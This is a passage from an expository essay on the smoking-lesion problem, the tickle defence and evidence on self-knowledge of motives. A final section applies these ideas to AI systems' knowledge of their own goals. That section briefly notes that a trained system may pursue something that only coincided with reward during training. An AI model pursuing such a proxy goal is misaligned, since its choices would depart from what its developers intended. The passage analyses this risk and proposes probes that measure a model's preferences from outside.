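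For the smoker, the new formula removes the access requirement. If she has the craving, the probability of the lesion given D is 0.69 whether she smokes or abstains, however unsure she is. If she doesn't have it, the probability is 0.03 either way. Smoking is better by 1 in both cases. She can work this out by considering each case in turn, without knowing which is true.

This reasoning succeeds only because she is sure that she would rather smoke than not. In Isaacs and Levinstein's own example, Susan also knows that she would rather smoke any cigarette than none, but she doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, and one of these preferences is a sign of disease. If she weren't sure that she wanted to smoke at all, the formula would still pick the right act for her actual desires, which is smoking if she wants to and abstaining if she doesn't, but she couldn't tell which act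 that was.

Isaacs and Levinstein accept that their rule can be hard to follow. A self-confident agent would bet her life against a nickel that her beliefs and desires are exactly what they are, and she might do so while expecting to lose and die. They reply that ordinary decision theories have a similar problem, because an agent who doesn't know her own probabilities can't tell what any theory recommends.

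A critic could also ask why the formula should stop at desires. If it may use facts that the agent doesn't know, why not use whether she has the lesion? Isaacs and Levinstein consider a similar question about a person's height. They answer that every decision theory already takes beliefs, desires and options as inputs, but not height. This is a principled place to stop. But they offer less support for their rule when acts and states are correlated, as in the lesion case. When acts and states are independent, a well-known theorem implies that an agent should expect to do better by using the extra information. The theorem doesn't hold in general when they are correlated, so Isaacs and Levinstein rely on the argument that more accurate probabilities must be better guides to action.

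The self-confident formula also doesn't help meet the route requirement. If the lesion also acts directly, as in the second calculation, the probabilities given D are still 0.72 and 0.43. The smoker's actual desires don't account for everything the lesion does, so her act is still bad news.

### More than one motive

Some philosophers think the experiments show less ignorance than sceptics suppose. In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Hubacher Haerle argues that sceptics rely on "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that each act has a single real cause. If an act can have several causes, a shopper who says she chose the right-hand stockings because they looked nicest may be right, even though their position also influenced her.

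The stockings' position may have made them look nicer, leading the shopper to choose them for their appearance, or position and appearance may have been separate causes of her choice. Hubacher Haerle's argument allows for either explanation, because the shopper's stated motive is a cause of her choice in both, and a person can know one cause of what she did without knowing all of them.

The difference is crucial for the tickle defence because the route requirement holds only on the first explanation. On the second, what the shopper says is true, but her choice is still evidence of whatever made position matter. So even if Hubacher Haerle is right that people know their motives, the tickle defence may still lack what it requires.

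An example from Wilson fits the more favourable explanation. A customer in a fast-food restaurant orders a chicken sandwich instead of her usual burger and says she felt like something healthier. Earlier that day she had seen a very overweight person, which made her think about her own weight. Hubacher Haerle considers her explanation incomplete but not wrong. The tickle defence can accept it too, because she knows she wants something healthy, and the earlier encounter affected her order by making her want it.

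Hubacher Haerle concedes that the argument doesn't work for choice blindness, where people give reasons for an option they rejected. Those reasons can't have caused the original choice. But Hubacher Haerle questions how much such elaborate trickery shows about ordinary life, and also admits that scepticism is more plausible if self-knowledge has to meet a stricter condition, that people can identify a cause that made a substantial difference. The tickle defence requires even more self-knowledge, since a hidden cause can undermine it even when the person has correctly named the most important cause.

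### What the agent believes about her choices

Eells's agent must also believe that common causes affect her choices through her beliefs and desires. Another calculation shows how much she can doubt this before the defence fails.

Suppose the lesion in fact works only through the craving, and the smoker knows for certain that she has the craving. She reads sceptical psychology and comes to think there is an even chance that the lesion also acts directly, as in the second calculation. Averaging the two possibilities, she expects 92.5% of people with the lesion and the craving to smoke, and 87.5% of those with the craving alone. The probability that she has the lesion becomes about 0.70 if she smokes and 0.57 if she abstains. Smoking is now worth about −6.0 and abstaining about −5.7, so she should abstain.

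She has lost the defence because she partly believes the psychology she read, even though it may be wrong and her body and desires have not changed. In this example, assigning a probability of about 40% to the direct effect is enough to change the advice.

An evidential decision theorist could reply that all advice depends on what people believe. Causal decision theory might also tell the smoker to stop if she came to believe, even falsely, that smoking causes cancer. But that belief would be about the effects of smoking, whereas here she has changed her mind only about what makes people smoke. It seems odd that this should give her a reason to go without a cigarette, and causal decision theory avoids that result.

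Confidence about one's desires is enough to make the two theories agree, even if it is mistaken. A smoker who is wrongly certain that she has no craving will put the probability of the lesion at 0.03 whether or not she smokes. On both theories, she should then smoke. Most of the people who noticed nothing in the photograph experiment thought that they would spot a swap. If people are as confident about their desires, the two theories may agree for many of them. The theories may stop agreeing if reading the research makes those people less confident.

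### Written goals and learned goals

One contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, argues that the smoking lesion is a poor objection to evidential decision theory for AI systems. The contributor reasons that an AI would know its own utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. It would therefore know whether it valued the equivalent of smoking, and it would learn nothing more from its choice.

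This is plausible for a program whose goal someone has written down. A delivery robot, for example, might score each route by a formula in its code, giving 5 points for speed and 2 for saving fuel. If a fault can affect its choices only by changing these numbers, and the robot can read them before it chooses, the robot meets the access and timing requirements better than any person could. Isaacs and Levinstein mention reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, as a similar real example. The reward is an explicit number, and the system may also store explicit probabilities, including its probability of taking each action.

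Even then, the program must be able to read the formula as well as use it. A simple chess program scores positions without any information about how it does so. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a robot called Hal whose builders can't make it certain of its own beliefs and desires. Isaacs and Levinstein recommend giving Hal a self-confident decision rule, which would let it benefit from facts about itself that it doesn't know. But a faulty circuit that sometimes turned the delivery robot left, whatever the scores, would violate the route requirement, and reading the formula would not reveal the fault.

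A learned system may have no such formula to read. In reinforcement learning, developers use a reward signal to adjust the system during training. The finished system need not calculate the reward when it acts, and it may have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with reward in training. If so, a system that knew the reward formula would know what its developers encouraged, which could differ from what it now tends to choose.

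A language model's preferences are spread over billions of parameters, none of which is labelled as the value of an outcome. The models that learned to choose flats for Macbeth had no list of his preferences, and without practice their reports of how they weighed a flat's features were only moderately accurate. They were roughly like the smoker with an unreliable impression of her craving.

Developers can give a model a written description of its intended goals, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty copy and a normal one could both recite it.

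A more promising approach would be to measure the model's preferences from outside. Developers could train a probe, like the one in Rubin and colleagues' experiment, to estimate a preference from the model's internal activity, and show the model the result before it chooses. Nobody has shown that a probe can measure a model's goals as accurately as the smoker's calculation would require. A probe for one preference could also miss a fault that doesn't act through that preference.

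Knowing its utility function doesn't always protect an AI either. The same contributor describes an investment program that uses evidential decision theory and estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the program's behaviour, and who knows whether the scandal is real, sends it a request for money if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't, but not otherwise. Once the request arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so the program pays. Knowing exactly how much it values money doesn't help, because the request depends on what the program will do and not only on what it wants.
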